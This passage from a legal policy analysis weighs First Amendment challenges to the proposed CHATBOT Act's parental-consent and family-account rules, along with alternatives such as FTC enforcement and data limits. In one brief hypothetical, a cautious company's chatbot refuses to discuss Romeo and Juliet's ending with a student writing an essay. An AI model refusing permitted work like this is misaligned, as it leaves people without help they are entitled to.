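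The Georgia ruling decided much less. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law rather than one use of it. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explains that NetChoice named some well-known services the Georgia law covers but didn't identify the full range. The judges therefore never decided whether Georgia may require consent. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* and MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) describe rulings on whether the other two states' laws can operate while challenges proceed.

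Anyone who challenged the whole CHATBOT Act would likewise need evidence about companion apps used by 9-year-olds as well as general assistants used by 17-year-olds. A narrower case would be easier to prove. For instance, a 17-year-old could sue over needing consent to use a chatbot for history homework. Bringing the case herself would also avoid the problem NetChoice met in Ohio, and two minors did join the Texas lawsuit. But if she won, the order might protect only her, because in 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited judges' power to block a policy for everyone.

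### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

These arguments assume that the First Amendment covers conversations with a chatbot, which no appeals court has settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed and said she wasn't ready to hold that the output was speech. Thayer writes that she doubted whether anyone expresses anything when a company leaves the choice of words to a language model. Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle the families' lawsuits, according to Legis1, so this case is unlikely to produce an appeal on the question.

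Jung, a lawyer at the technology-law think tank TechFreedom, takes the opposite view in *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, saying that chatbot output is generally protected speech and that minors have a right to receive it.

His argument doesn't require a chatbot to have rights of its own. In *Lamont*, the Court protected Americans who wanted to read foreign publications, even though the publishers had no obvious claim under the US Constitution. Users also write their own side of each conversation. If a 16-year-old drafts a speech about her school's dress code with a chatbot's help, the speech is hers, however a court treats the chatbot's suggestions.

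Thayer says a chatbot is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary is. The comparison supports his claim that chatbots differ from social media, where people debate one another. But the First Amendment also protects private writing, so the comparison doesn't show that the amendment is irrelevant. The comparison is also awkward for a supporter of the family account, which would make companies give parents access to their child's chats.

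If courts decide that chatbot conversations aren't speech, the consent rule would need only a rational basis and would easily survive a challenge. If they are speech, the April text would probably face intermediate scrutiny, the standard Thayer expects for a rule that applies to all chatbots.

### What the substitute added

Axios reported that committee staff wanted to write a law that courts wouldn't strike down, and the April text seems to reflect that aim. It regulates accounts, settings and data rather than what a chatbot may discuss, an approach Thayer also recommends to legislators. A challenger could still call it content-based because it exempts educational products and customer service. Ohio's law exempts sites where people can only review products or comment on news stories, and Clay treated that law as content-based.

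The August substitute is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because its duties on obscene material and suicidal ideation depend on what the chatbot says. The duty on obscene material is fairly safe, because governments may already keep such material from minors. The duty on suicidal ideation has a compelling purpose, but a cautious company might block a lot of lawful speech to meet it. For example, its chatbot might refuse to discuss the ending of *Romeo and Juliet* with a 16-year-old writing an essay on the play. A court could strike down the duty on suicidal ideation and leave the family account in place.

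The CHATBOT Act's rules on settings might also count as regulation of speech. EFF says federal courts have largely blocked state laws that dictate how online services design their products, including laws in California, Texas and Arkansas. EFF was discussing Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, but the CHATBOT Act would also dictate design by switching off notifications and unprompted messages for every teenager on the consent-only route.

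### What Congress could do instead

Alternatives matter most under strict scrutiny, where a law can fail if a less restrictive measure would work as well. In 2004 the Supreme Court continued to block a federal law on online pornography, partly because parents could install filtering software, which would restrict less speech. Critics of the CHATBOT Act have proposed several alternatives, some of which would also require knowing who is a minor.

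EFF would start with existing law, which already lets regulators act against companies that deceive customers about an AI product. Lawmakers have urged the FTC to pursue makers that exaggerate the educational value of their AI toys. Such enforcement doesn't require a company to know a user's age, because a claim can be shown to be false regardless of who reads it. Enforcing COPPA does depend on age, since it protects only children under 13. Existing law also works mostly after harm has happened, so the government would argue that it can't replace a rule that applies from sign-up.

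EFF also wants Congress to learn from the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots, which began in September 2025 with orders to seven companies. EFF says the agency is examining how companies test their products, protect children and teens, comply with COPPA and enforce age limits. The answers could show how many minors current systems miss and help Congress judge whether the CHATBOT Act's knowledge standard would lead to more age checks. The inquiry itself wouldn't require age checks, but it wouldn't protect anyone either, and it could be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024.

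Reason Foundation wants Congress to encourage voluntary parental controls and family accounts, and to bar states from setting stricter rules than any federal chatbot law. It doesn't say what incentive Congress should offer. Of the critics' proposals, voluntary controls most resemble the filters that the Supreme Court preferred in 2004. A parent who sets them up tells the company that the user is a child, so the company doesn't need to check other users. But the controls only help children whose parents see a need for them, and Adam Raine's parents thought ChatGPT was a study tool. The limit on state rules would mainly spare companies from following different rules in each state, and it would override stricter protections that the April text lets states keep.

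Other proposals limit what companies can do with data. According to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a statement from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Markey's bill would restrict manipulative design and stop companies from training AI models on minors' data. The committee removed minors' right to sue under the bill before approving it. These limits wouldn't make teenagers ask permission to use a chatbot, so they largely avoid the objection based on *Brown*. But they depend on age because they protect only minors, so EFF expects the bill to lead to age gates. EFF also dislikes a clause letting companies collect a known minor's data to test for harm.

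The People-First Chatbot Act, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced in July, depends on age less. As EPIC (2026) describes it, every user could see and delete stored conversations, and companies would have to assess their chatbots every month for risks such as emotional dependence. A company would need to know a user's age for two of the other rules:

- It could train AI on an adult's conversations with consent, but never on a minor's.
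- It would have to disable harmful design features for minors.

A company could avoid checking ages by applying both protections to everyone. But it would then lose training data, which gives it a commercial reason to sort adults from minors instead.

Another mild option, from Thayer's own paper, is to make companies publish their risk assessments. Parents could then compare chatbots without anyone reading a child's messages. But Thayer also suggests that companies publish how many minors they detect and how often those minors type words such as "suicide", which would require estimating ages and scanning conversations.

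In court, the government would argue that limits on data don't achieve the family account's purpose, because they wouldn't help a mother learn that her son was planning to kill himself. The critics' best reply may be that an alert could warn her without the full transcript. OpenAI already sends such alerts, so a judge applying strict scrutiny would ask why Congress had to include the transcript as well.
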